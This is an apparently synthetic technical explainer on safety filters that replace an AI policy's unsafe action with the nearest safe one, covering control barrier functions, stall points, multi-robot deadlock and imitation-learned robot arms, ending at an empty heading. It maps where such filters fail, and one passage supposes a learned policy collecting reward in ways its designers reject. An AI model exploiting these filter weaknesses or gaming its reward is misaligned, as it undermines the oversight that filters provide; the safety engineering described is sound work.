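# When Correcting an AI's Action to the Nearest Safe One Distorts Its Intent

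## What projecting an action onto a safe set means

A safety filter passes an automated agent's safe actions unchanged and alters the unsafe ones before they take effect. Engineers fit such filters to aircraft, cars, robot arms and language models. The agent usually follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. In recent systems, a neural network has learned this rule from data or from trial and error. One common kind of filter replaces an unsafe action with the closest permitted one. The replacement satisfies the constraint but may not serve the original action's purpose, because two actions can be close together and still lead to very different results.

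### The loop of proposal, check, correction and execution

A robot with a safety filter repeats the same steps many times a second. The policy takes in the current state and proposes an action, such as a velocity or a motor torque. A monitor checks the proposal against the constraints, and if the proposal fails, the filter computes a substitute. The motors carry out the proposal or its substitute, the state changes, and the policy proposes again. Control engineers often call the *proposed action* "nominal" or "desired" and the *executed action* "actual". *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposals the monitor rejects.

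This arrangement is appealing because engineers have to verify only the filter, not the policy. A large neural network is usually too complex for anyone to prove that it will never issue a dangerous command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore leaves performance to the policy and safety to a simpler filter. Verifying the filter gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace the policy. A capable but unverified policy gets a safety guarantee without retraining. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes such filters as a common addition to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

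The guarantee holds only if the system starts in a safe state, the filter's model covers how the machine really moves, and the sensors report the state to within a known error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists these among the limits of the whole approach.

A safe set is the set of states, or of actions available in a given state, that satisfy the stated constraints. However, a state can satisfy the constraints now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. A useful safe set therefore includes only states from which some course of action avoids a violation permanently. Wang and colleagues compute one for a small vehicle on a race track. The safe region shrinks inward from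 the edges of the track as speed rises, since a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn. The safe actions in a particular state are those that keep the vehicle within the set of safe states.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works on safe reinforcement learning, the training of a policy by trial, error and numerical reward, and sorted the methods by what each does to an action. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for a fallback, regardless of how close the two are. The fallback may come from a failsafe controller or be a safe action drawn at random. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal under a chosen measure of distance. *Masking* removes the unsafe options before the agent chooses. For example, if a driving policy gives probability 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to steering left and 0.2 to braking, and accelerating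 is unsafe, the mask sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Systems that hold a language model to a fixed format mask the options for its next word fragment in the same way.

Projection is the only one of these methods that depends on a distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable distance may not exist. The distance between two velocities is easy to measure, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between braking and steering left.

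One form of replacement is called *least-restrictive* filtering. The filter leaves the policy in full control until the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent failure, then switches to the fallback. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) defines this rule using a value V for each state, which is positive while the system has a safety margin and zero at the edge of the states from which it can no longer avoid failure. The filter executes the policy's proposed action while V is above zero, and the safest available action once V reaches zero.

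The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter works this way, with a human pilot as the policy. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Staying close to the unconscious pilot's commands would have been a poor choice. The system's requirements ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and its developers counted an activation as a nuisance if at least 1.5 seconds remained to act.

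A filter that corrects towards the proposal solves a small optimisation problem at every step instead of handing control to a fallback. Wang and colleagues explain that when a policy keeps driving the system towards the boundary, a switching filter flips back and forth between policy and fallback, which produces chatter and erratic motion, whereas the closest-action filter adjusts smoothly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) adds that a fallback optimised for safety alone ignores the task. The robot filter in that paper draws one or two hundred candidate actions, discards those below a safety threshold and executes the remaining one nearest to the proposal.

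A least-restrictive filter keeps the set of states in which it intervenes small. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters on roughly this basis, by the states in which each stays inactive. A closest-action filter instead keeps each correction small, but may correct more often. Neither the size of that set nor the size of a correction measures how the correction affects the task.

The nearest safe action is not necessarily the best one available. When Krasowski and colleagues trained policies to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projecting them. They also observed that a projected action usually lands on the boundary of the safe set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. The result does not rank the methods in general, because stabilising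 a quadrotor in two dimensions is a simple task, and they call for tests on harder ones.

### The formula, and a robot on its way to a doorway

Write p for the proposed action and e for the executed one. Projection sets

e = the safe action a for which ‖a − p‖² is smallest,

where ‖a − p‖² is the squared straight-line distance, the sum of the squared differences between the components of a and p. If the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, exactly one action is nearest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume convexity for this reason. A set with a hole in it can have two equally near actions on opposite sides of the hole, and the filter then needs some further rule to pick one. Many proposals can also share a single nearest action, which Markgraf and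 colleagues call action aliasing and which matters most while an agent is still learning. And if no safe action exists, the formula has no solution. It does not identify the least harmful option, as *FAITH* (2026) points out.

The simplest constraint is linear. It has the form g·a ≤ b, where g is a fixed vector, b is a number and g·a multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. In many robots such a constraint comes from a control barrier function, which turns a requirement on states into a condition on each action. The solution then fits on one line:

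e = p − max(0, (g·p − b) / (g·g)) g

The quantity g·p − b is the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit. If it is zero or negative, the proposal is safe, the maximum is zero and p passes through unchanged. If it is positive, the filter moves p straight back to the limit. This move is along the direction of g, which comes from the constraint, and the formula does not take the proposal's purpose into account.

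A delivery robot is heading for a doorway 4 metres to the east and 2 metres to the north. It proposes the velocity (2, 1), in metres per second east and north, which would get it there in two seconds. Somebody is working nearby, so the constraint limits the eastward component to 0.5. Here g is (1, 0) and b is 0.5. The proposal exceeds the limit by 1.5, so the filter moves it that distance and executes (0.5, 1). The robot's heading changes from about 27 degrees north of east to about 63, so it now travels mostly north.

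It could also have slowed down without changing direction. Dividing both components by four gives (0.5, 0.25), which satisfies the same constraint and still points at the doorway. This action is √(1.5² + 0.75²), or about 1.68, from the proposal. The filter does not select it because it is 12 per cent farther from the proposal than the nearest safe action.

A different distance can reverse the choice. Suppose we split any change of velocity into a part along the original heading and a part across it, and define the squared distance as the square of the first part plus w times the square of the second. The change from (2, 1) to (0.5, 1) then has a squared distance of 1.8 + 0.45w. Braking involves no sideways change, so its squared distance is 2.81 for every w. The two are equal at w = 2.25, and braking is nearer for any larger w. Of all safe velocities, the nearest has an eastward component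 of 0.5 and a northward component of (w + 4) / (4w + 1). The northward component is 1 when w is 1, as in the ordinary projection, and approaches 0.25 as w grows.

| Action | Velocity | Straight-line distance from proposal | Heading | Position after two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | (2, 1) | 0 | 27° | (4, 2), the doorway |
| Nearest safe action | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 63° | (1, 2) |
| Nearest with w = 10 | (0.5, 0.34) | 1.64 | 34° | (1, 0.68) |
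| Braking along the heading | (0.5, 0.25) | 1.68 | 27° | (1, 0.5) |

The weighted distance gives the worse correction for some tasks. Suppose a second robot has to draw alongside a cart moving north at 1 metre per second, and it also proposes (2, 1). For this robot (0.5, 1) is the better correction, because it keeps the robot level with the cart and closes the gap more slowly, while braking along the heading makes the robot fall behind. The filter receives the same proposal and constraint for both robots, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Choosing a distance means guessing which parts of an action matter. The straight-line distance weights them all equally, in whatever units the programmer happened to use.

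Several researchers have tried better guesses. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) replaces the straight-line distance with a weighted one whose weights vary with the state, and derives a condition under which the weighted version performs better. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) uses a filter that slows or stops a robot along the path its policy has planned. Hobbs and colleagues mention measuring the deviation as it accumulates over time. This relates to a weakness that no weighting of a single action removes, which is that keeping the deviation small at each instant does not optimise the return on the task, as *FAITH* observes.

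### The safety layer

Projection entered deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network serves as the policy, in 2017 and 2018. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) added a final layer that replaces the network's proposed action with the closest one that satisfies a set of constraints. They tested it on an industrial robot arm, both simulated and real, but had to write the constraints by hand. A few months later, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) introduced the "safety layer", which learns its constraints from data and reduces the correction to the one-line formula above.

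Their method starts from a measurable quantity that has to stay below a limit, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall. A small neural network learns, from 1,000 episodes of random actions, how much each component of an action raises or lowers that quantity in the next time step. The network outputs the vector g for the current state, and b is the limit minus the current reading. The closed form holds when at most one constraint is active at a time, which Dalal and colleagues consider reasonable for an agent that has only one nearest obstacle.

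They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two in which the agent sets the velocity of a ball and two in which it fires the thrusters of a spaceship between walls. With the layer, the agent broke no constraint in ten runs of each task. With penalties for approaching the walls, the usual alternative, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. In the spaceship tasks, the agent learned successfully only with the layer.

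These are strong results for safety, but the tasks suited projection. In the ball tasks, the filter acts when the ball comes within 0.1 of the edge of a box of side 1, and the target never appears within 0.2 of an edge. Pushing the ball away from the wall therefore also pushes it towards the target. The experiments measured reward and violations in a setting where the nearest safe action seldom conflicted with the useful one.

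### Intent, ordinary cost and distortion

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, draw a distinction that helps explain why the safe action nearest to an AI's proposal may not preserve its intent. They separate people's values, which belong in the objective that an AI system optimises, from people's needs, which the system must satisfy at all times and which enter as hard constraints. They want to extend safety filters from robots to AI systems in general, and give the example of a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. Advice to put a bowl in the microwave is fine until the child picks a metal one. A filter that changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl meets the need and preserves the purpose. In such a system, the filter receives the needs as explicit constraints, but the values stay inside the policy, which passes the filter only a proposed action. The filter therefore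 has to use distance from that action as a proxy for everything else the policy was optimising for.

The intent of an action is the outcome it was meant to bring about, and the agent, the user and the designers may each have one. If the agent is a learned policy, its intent is only the outcome that makes the action score well by the policy's own objective. In the microwave case, the user wants a warm meal. The designers want both the meal and the child's safety, and they have usually accepted doing somewhat worse on the meal to protect the child. These intents can conflict. A policy may have learned to collect reward in a way its designers would reject, and they installed the filter to frustrate that kind of intent. A driver may want to brake later than the designers think wise.

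*Distortion* occurs when a correction satisfies the constraint but brings about an outcome that neither the agent nor the designers wanted. It differs from the slower or abandoned tasks that designers ordinarily accept for the sake of safety. If the delivery robot brakes along its heading, it reaches the doorway after eight seconds instead of two, and the designers accept that delay to protect the person nearby. Krasowski and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which an over-cautious safety check can leave an automated car with no permitted action except to stand at the side of the road forever. The safe set there is too small, so choosing differently among the permitted actions would not get the car moving. If the same safe set contained another action that would have served the intent, the loss came from the correction and not from the constraint. This test is hard to apply because designers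 seldom write down which losses they have accepted.

Whether a changed heading does harm depends partly on how often the robot re-aims. If the delivery robot commits to two seconds of motion before it looks again, the projected velocity leaves it at (1, 2), an unintended position three metres west of the doorway. If it re-aims many times a second, it turns north, then moves slowly east, and arrives after eight seconds. Braking would have taken just as long, because the eastward speed limit determines the travel time on both routes. The detour is then harmless unless there is an obstacle along it.

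Judging a correction takes more than the proposed action, the executed action and the distance between them. It also requires knowing why the agent proposed its action and what followed from the correction, whether over the next few seconds of driving or over thousands of training steps. The possible fixes differ considerably: using another distance, using another constraint, training the policy to work with the filter, or having the filter return the proposal to the agent for a second attempt.

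## A robot that stalls at an obstacle under a control barrier function

The delivery robot in the previous section changed course and still reached its doorway. In other layouts, the nearest safe velocity is zero, so a robot that would otherwise always reach its goal stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. It breaks no constraint, and none of its parts has failed. Control theorists have studied these stalls closely since 2020, and for filters built on a control barrier function, they can calculate where a robot will stop and whether a small nudge will free it.

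### The barrier condition and the program that enforces it

A control barrier function, or CBF, assigns every state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot that must stay out of a disc, h can be the squared distance from the disc's centre minus the squared radius.

As the robot moves, h changes. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the control, f is the motion that happens without any control, and B describes what the control does to the state. Then h changes at the rate ∇h·(f + Bu), where the gradient ∇h is a vector pointing in the direction in which h rises fastest. The CBF condition sets a lower limit on this rate:

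∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The decay function α is zero at zero and increases with h. The condition therefore lets h fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, more slowly as the robot gets closer, and not at all on the boundary. If α(h) = ah for some positive number a, then h is at least h(0)e^(−at) after t seconds. If the robot starts inside the safe set, h(0) is positive, so h stays positive and the robot stays inside.

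This argument works only if the robot always has a control that satisfies the condition. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, therefore define a CBF as a function for which every safe state has at least one such control. If h is only the distance to the wall for the speeding car in the previous section, the brakes cannot instantly change how fast h is falling, and the condition fails for any reasonable α. The designer needs an h that also accounts for speed.

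Once the state is known, the condition is linear in u. The filter can then find the permitted control nearest to the proposal p by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

minimise ‖u − p‖² over all u that satisfy the CBF condition.

For a robot whose control is its velocity, f is zero and Bu is u. The solution is the one-line projection formula with g = −∇h and b = α(h), so any correction adds velocity in the direction of ∇h. For a disc-shaped obstacle, this direction is straight away from the centre.

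### Where the correction cancels the proposal

A robot at position x has its goal at the origin and proposes the velocity p = −x. Without a filter, it drives straight to the goal from any starting point, slowing down as it gets near. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 metre centred at (2, 0), so the barrier function is h(x) = ‖x − (2, 0)‖² − 1, with α(h) = h. The robot approaches the disc along the horizontal axis from the right.

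At (5, 0) it proposes to move towards the goal at 5 metres per second, and the filter lets it move at 1.33. At (4, 0) it proposes 4 and gets 0.75. At (3.1, 0) it proposes 3.1 and gets about 0.1. At (3, 0), on the edge of the disc, the proposal is (−3, 0), h is zero and the gradient is (2, 0), so the condition forbids any movement to the left. The filter adds (3, 0) and the executed velocity is zero. Since the robot has not moved, it proposes the same velocity at the next step and the filter cancels it again. (Strictly speaking the robot never quite gets to (3, 0), but creeps towards it, closing about 63 per cent of the remaining gap each second.)

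The robot could have moved safely at (3, 0) with the permitted velocity (0, 1), which would have started it on its way round the disc. But (0, 1) is √10, or about 3.16, from the proposed velocity, while standing still is 3 from it. The filter stops the robot because stopping is about 5 per cent nearer to the proposal. The designers built the controller to take the robot to the goal, and a permitted action would have helped it get there, so this is distortion in the sense of the previous section.

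Control papers call a point like (3, 0) an undesired equilibrium; "stall point" is shorter. Mestres and colleagues prove that x is a stall point exactly when h(x) = 0 and

F(x) = δ B G⁻¹ Bᵀ ∇h(x) for some negative number δ,

where F is the rate at which the state would change under the unfiltered proposal and G is the matrix of weights in the filter's distance. For a velocity-controlled robot and the straight-line distance, this reduces to p = δ∇h, which says that the proposal points directly into the obstacle. At (3, 0) the equation is (−3, 0) = δ(2, 0), so δ = −1.5 and the robot stalls.

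The proposal and the gradient are parallel at only one other point on the edge of the disc, (1, 0), on the side facing the goal. There (−1, 0) = δ(−2, 0), so δ = 0.5. δ is positive because the proposal already leads away from the disc, so the filter does not act.

### Whether a small nudge frees the robot

A real robot is never exactly on the axis. Suppose it is touching the disc a small distance y to one side. The proposal points at the goal, so it has a sideways part that draws the robot back towards the axis at speed y. But the surface is curved. At this offset it has tilted by an angle of about y/R, where R is its radius of curvature, so the proposal no longer points squarely into it. The filter removes only the part of the proposal that does. The proposal's length is d, the distance to the goal, and the tilt therefore adds an outward sliding speed of (d/R)y. The net effect is

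rate of change of y = (d/R − 1) y.

For the disc, d is 3 and R is 1, so the offset grows exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, increasing more than sevenfold each second. A robot that starts on the edge one centimetre off the axis slides round the disc and leaves it after about 2.9 seconds, at (1.5, 0.87), where it has a clear line to the goal. Starting ten times closer to the axis adds only 1.15 seconds.

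A flat wall has the opposite effect. If we replace the disc with a block whose far side runs straight from (3, −2) to (3, 2), R is infinite, the rate is −1, and any offset decays. A robot touching the wall at (3, 1.5) proposes (−3, −1.5). The filter removes the first component and leaves the second, so the robot slides down towards the middle of the wall, away from a corner only half a metre above it. It comes to rest at (3, 0) and slides back there if pushed slightly to either side.

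| Surface at the stall point, 3 m from the goal | R | Rate d/R − 1 | Slightly displaced robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc of radius 1 m | 1 | 2 | escapes |
| Gently bulging wall | 6 | −0.5 | returns |
| Flat wall | infinite | −1 | returns |
| Dent of radius 1 m | −1 | −4 | returns quickly |

The stall point on the flat wall is *stable*, meaning that it attracts robots from every nearby position. The stall point on the disc is a *saddle point*, which attracts robots arriving along the axis and repels those to either side. With the proposal −x, a disc can produce only a saddle, because the goal lies outside the disc and d is therefore always more than twice R.

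The weighted distance from the previous section doesn't remove the stall point. Suppose the distance again weights a change of velocity across the robot's heading w times as heavily as a change along it. At (3, 0) the correction lies along the heading, so the filter still cancels the whole proposed velocity. A small offset from the axis grows at a rate of 2/w instead of 2. With w = 10, the value that kept the delivery robot close to its heading, an offset takes ten times as long to double.

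### How the problem came to light

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found stable stall points in a closely related design that Tabuada had helped propose in 2014. Its quadratic program computes the smallest control that satisfies two constraints, rather than correcting a separately proposed action. The first constraint is the CBF condition, which is strict. The second requires progress towards the goal, measured by a Lyapunov function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. The program can relax the second constraint for a penalty, so safety takes priority over progress when the two conflict.

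In one example, a velocity-controlled robot has to get past a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3), with the Lyapunov function V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂². It gets stuck at (0, 4.5), a stable equilibrium on the far side of the disc from the goal. One simulated robot started at (4, 4), well clear of the disc, and never reached the goal.

A disc can trap a robot here because the level sets of this V are not circles. When the robot is offset from the axis by y, V pulls it back with strength 6y, while the tilt of the disc pushes it outward with strength (4.5/1.5)y, or 3y. If the level sets were circles, the pull would be only y, and the robot would slide free. The general condition that Reis and colleagues derive also compares the curvature of V with the curvature of h, scaled so that the two gradients match.

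In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) then located all the stall points of this design under weaker assumptions. One of their examples has a round V and a disc of radius 2 at (0, 4), which is the layout with the disc at (2, 0) rotated 90 degrees and doubled in size. Every simulated path reached the goal except one, which ended at (0, 6). They proved that this stall point exists no matter how heavily the program penalizes lost progress.

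They also found stall points in the interior of the safe set. In a second example, the goal is the only interior resting point when the penalty is below 16/105, or about 0.15, and two more appear above that value. Even at a penalty of 0.1, though, the simulated paths ended at two stall points on the boundary.

A filter that corrects a separate proposal does better in this respect. Mestres and colleagues show that it can add stall points only on the boundary of the safe set. But a robot stalled there has no safety margin left, and Reis and Aguiar (2024) warn in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* that this can force designers to choose very conservative margins.

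### Why another barrier function does not help

Many different functions h describe the same safe set, but switching from one to another cannot remove the stall points, as Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2024) proved in *Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability*. Any two such functions are zero on the same boundary, so their gradients there point the same way and differ only in length. The decay function is also zero there, whichever one the engineer picks. The two CBF conditions therefore permit the same controls at every boundary point, and the filter outputs the same one.

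For example, multiplying the disc's h by ‖x‖² + 1, a factor that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, gives a different function for the same disc. Its gradient at (3, 0) is (20, 0) instead of (2, 0), and δ changes from −1.5 to −0.15, but the filter still cancels the whole proposal.

The decay function affects only how the robot approaches the stall point. With α(h) = 10h, the filter doesn't change the robot's motion until it reaches about (3.4, 0) and then brakes it much harder, but the robot still stops at (3, 0). Chen and colleagues show that, for safety filters, the stability of a stall point also doesn't depend on the decay function, and that it is the same for all barrier functions within a broad class whose curvatures on the boundary are suitably related.

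Where the robot stalls therefore depends on the shape of the safe set, the proposed action, how the robot moves and the distance the filter minimises. Tuning the barrier is the easiest change for an engineer to make, but it changes none of these.

### How many stall points there must be

For a system with two state variables and one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of stall points, k, is odd, provided that each is either stable or a saddle. Of these, (k + 1)/2 are saddles and (k − 1)/2 are stable. The disc has k = 1, a single saddle. The block has a stable stall point in the middle of its far side, so it must also have at least two saddles. If its corners are slightly rounded, the saddles lie at the two far corners and separate the robots that slide back to the middle from those that get round the end. In a bounded room with no obstacle inside, k is even and half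 of the stall points are stable.

Mestres and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Daniel Koditschek which implies that, with a bounded obstacle, no continuous safe controller can bring a robot to the goal from every starting point. Roughly speaking, some robots pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a continuous rule cannot send the robots on the dividing line to either side. At best, the controller creates a single saddle point, which stops only the robots that start exactly on that line.

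Whether a designer gets this result depends on the proposal. Engineers usually describe a linear controller for a system with two state variables by two eigenvalues, which measure how fast the unfiltered system settles at the goal. For a circular obstacle and a linear system with full control over both variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that, for any two negative eigenvalues, some controller leaves only a saddle and another with the same eigenvalues creates a stable stall point. A designer therefore cannot distinguish the two controllers by testing how quickly they settle without the filter.

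A peanut-shaped obstacle lying across the robot's path traps it in the dent on the side away from the goal, no matter how strongly the proposal pulls each coordinate towards the goal. For a U-shaped obstacle and a system with one control and two state variables, the same paper finds a stable stall point under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. A nonlinear controller might still avoid it.

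### Convex safe sets, cycles and runaway motion

A robot can stall even when the straight path to its goal is safe. In another example from Mestres and colleagues, the robot has to stay inside a disc of radius √10, about 3.16, centred at (0, 2). This safe set is convex, so the straight line to the goal is safe from every point in it, and a robot that proposed −x would never stall. The example instead uses a linear controller that swings the robot outward before bringing it back. At (3, 3), on the boundary, it proposes (9, 3), which points away from the goal and straight out of the disc. The filter cancels this motion, so the robot stays at (3, 3), which is a stable stall point.

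A filtered robot can also move forever without reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional example with a spherical obstacle of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0). Without the filter, the robot spirals into the goal. Its distance along the x-axis shrinks exponentially at a rate of 1 per second and its distance from the axis at a rate of 6 per second, while it turns about the axis at 1 radian per second. On the far side of the sphere, the filter removes the motion into the surface and leaves the turning. The robot can then end up circling on the surface, 2.4 along the axis and about 0.92 from it, once every 6.3 seconds. The circle lies on the boundary, so no choice of barrier or decay function removes it.

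Comparing the pull towards the axis with the tilt of the surface, as for the disc, shows that this circle is unstable, so few robots would stay on it. Robots that touch the sphere inside the circle slide to a stable stall point at (3, 0, 0), and those that touch it outside the circle get past, so the stall point is a greater danger than the circle. For systems with two state variables, Mestres and colleagues prove that a linear decay function with a steep enough slope rules out cycles.

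Trajectories can also grow without bound. For every linear system with fewer controls than state variables, Mestres and colleagues show how to construct a safe set in which some starting points lead to unbounded motion. One example is a cart whose control is its acceleration and whose velocity must be at least its position minus 1. The cart may rest at position 0, but at position 2 it must move forward at a speed of at least 1, which takes it to positions where the required speed is higher. No controller that satisfies the constraint can bring it back, so choosing a different correction would not help. If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, then for any chosen bounded region, a steep enough linear decay function keeps the trajectories that start there bounded.

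### Remedies for a single robot

Sensor noise or a small random push usually frees a robot stalled at a saddle point. Stable stall points require a stronger remedy, and most of those suggested change the proposed action or the Lyapunov function behind it.

Reis and colleagues let the quadratic program rotate V about the goal while the robot moves. A stall requires the gradients of V and h to line up, so an extra constraint keeps them from doing so near the boundary. In their simulation with the disc at (0, 3), robots from all the earlier starting points now reached the goal. The method assumes a convex obstacle and control over every direction of motion. It also needs a V that is not round, since rotating a round one changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas object that the method assumes, without proving, that the enlarged program always has a solution. Reis and colleagues' theorem rules out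 stall points on the boundary, but it does not prove that every path ends at the goal.

Tan and Dimarogonas propose a remedy that needs no assumptions beyond those of the original design. They first apply a controller that would reach the goal on its own, then use the program to correct its output. This removes every unwanted stall point in the interior of the safe set and guarantees that robots that start near the goal converge to it. On the boundary, it removes only the stall points where the control has no immediate effect on h. At (3, 0) the robot's velocity does affect h, so a stall point can remain there.

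Reis and Aguiar aim to remove only the stable stall points and accept the saddles. They compute a new V that leaves no stable stall points, and the controller changes V smoothly towards it where necessary. The method handles several separate obstacles. It requires V and the barrier functions to be quadratic, which in practice means elliptical obstacles. The system must also be either linear, or fully actuated and stationary when no control is applied.

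They also discuss the drawbacks of two other approaches. One slightly perturbs the constraints when the robot stalls. This resolves some deadlocks, but a robot stalled on the boundary of the safe set may then leave it, so the method can lose the safety guarantee the filter was meant to provide. The other maps irregular obstacles into a space where they become balls that move out of the robot's way, but this mapping may be hard to compute.

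Another approach trains a group of neural networks to predict how long a robot will be deadlocked, and adjusts the decay function as the robot drives. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025) list this approach among the current remedies in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*. Adjusting the decay function can change a robot's path toward an obstacle, and so perhaps keep it out of a trap, but the result of Chen and colleagues implies that the adjustment cannot move a stall point or free a robot that has reached one.

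Designers can also choose the safe set to suit the controller. Mestres and colleagues show that if the safe set consists of all states where V is below some value, and the proposal always lowers V, the filter never has to act and no stall points appear. But this choice rules out all other safe space, which may include most of the places where the robot is supposed to work.

### Corners and other robots

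A robot stalls more easily when two or more constraints are active at once. At a single wall, the filter cancels the whole proposal only if it points straight into the wall. Where several boundaries meet, Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar show that the robot stalls if the proposal is any combination of pushes into them. In an inside corner with walls to the west and south, every proposal with both a westward and a southward part stalls the robot.

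Other robots can act as obstacles too. Suppose two robots have to swap places, one going from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) and the other the opposite way, while keeping their centres at least 1 metre apart. Each proposes the velocity that leads straight to its goal, and one filter corrects both. They meet with their centres half a metre either side of the origin. There, each proposes to drive into the other at 2.5 metres per second, the filter cancels both proposals, and neither moves again, although either could have moved aside.

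The position of one robot relative to the other behaves like the single robot at the disc. It must stay outside a circle of radius 1, and it stalls at a distance of 5 from its goal. The rate d/R − 1 is therefore 4, and in open space, two robots that are slightly out of line soon slip past each other. In a corridor too narrow for both, the walls prevent this, and one robot would have to back up. Backing up is far from the action either robot proposes, so a filter that picks the nearest safe action will not choose it.

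In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019) describe deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the corrections from a robot's neighbours exactly offset the pull of its goal. They prove that deadlocked arrangements always exist in the systems they study and lie on the boundary of the safe set. The analysis becomes roughly exponentially harder as the number of robots grows. Each robot runs their remedy separately, and they prove that it brings every robot to its goal without collisions. They simulated it with two and three robots and tested it on small wheeled Khepera-IV robots. A later study, *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022), identifies controller settings, starting positions and goals that lead to deadlock every time.

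A procedure for breaking deadlocks also needs a criterion for when to start, because a robot may have stopped only to let another pass. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator for this purpose and combines the task, collision avoidance and deadlock resolution in one controller.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, try to prevent deadlock. They use a "yielding matrix", a table of numbers that sets how far each robot gives way to each of the others, and derive conditions on the matrix and the robots' own controllers that exclude deadlock. In return, the design lets the robots violate the barrier condition by a limited amount and compensates with a larger safety margin. Part of the violation comes from the robots'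 limited braking power, and increasing the penalty for violations cannot eliminate that part.

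## Robot arms pushed away from the movements they were trained on

The robots in the previous section stalled even though each proposal was sensible for the robot's position. When a robot arm has learned its movements from people, a correction that moves it aside can make the next proposal worse, because its proposals are reliable only near the situations that people showed it. The arm may then hover above the object it should pick up, or reach for the wrong place, even though every executed action is safe.

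### Learning from demonstrations

To teach an arm a task, people steer it by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the commanded movement at each moment. In *imitation learning*, a neural network uses these recordings to learn to produce similar movements from similar observations. This method needs no reward, but the network learns what to do only in situations that appear in the recordings. Several of the teams below recorded between 50 and 430 demonstrations of a task on a real arm.

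If one person demonstrates reaching around a cup on the left and another on the right, a network that averages their movements will hit the cup. A *diffusion policy* avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them, step by step, into a movement that resembles the demonstrated ones. Depending on the random numbers, the arm may go left or right. *Flow matching* is a similar method. As *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) explains, the network computes a direction in which to shift the random numbers, and ten shifts typically turn them into a "chunk" of about ten future actions. Many vision-language-action models generate movements this way, including two that recur below, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia.

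The arm executes the first part of a chunk, takes new camera images and generates another chunk. In one setup below, a chunk contains 16 movements, and the arm executes the first six in a fifth of a second before it generates the next chunk.

### How a safe correction spoils the next proposal

Suppose an arm has learned to carry a sponge straight to a basket, and a milk carton now stands in the way. A filter lifts the gripper ten centimetres to clear the carton. No demonstration contains the view from that height, so the network has to extrapolate, and it may propose drifting sideways or releasing the sponge too early. Each poor movement leads to an even less familiar view. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *distribution shift*. Errors can compound even without a filter, as *TAIL-Safe* (2026) notes, but a filter adds deviations that nobody demonstrated.

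Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy removes a fifth of any deviation at each step within 2 cm of the demonstrated path, and adds a fifth farther out. After ten steps, a push of 1.5 cm has shrunk to less than 2 mm, but a push of 3 cm has grown to almost 19 cm. A real policy has no such sharp boundary, but a filter that minimises the size of each correction still does not account for where the demonstrations end.

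Generating actions in chunks slows recovery. The policy generates a whole chunk before the filter corrects any of it. Agarwal (2026) points out in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* that the remaining actions in the chunk therefore don't account for the correction.

### Braking along the planned path

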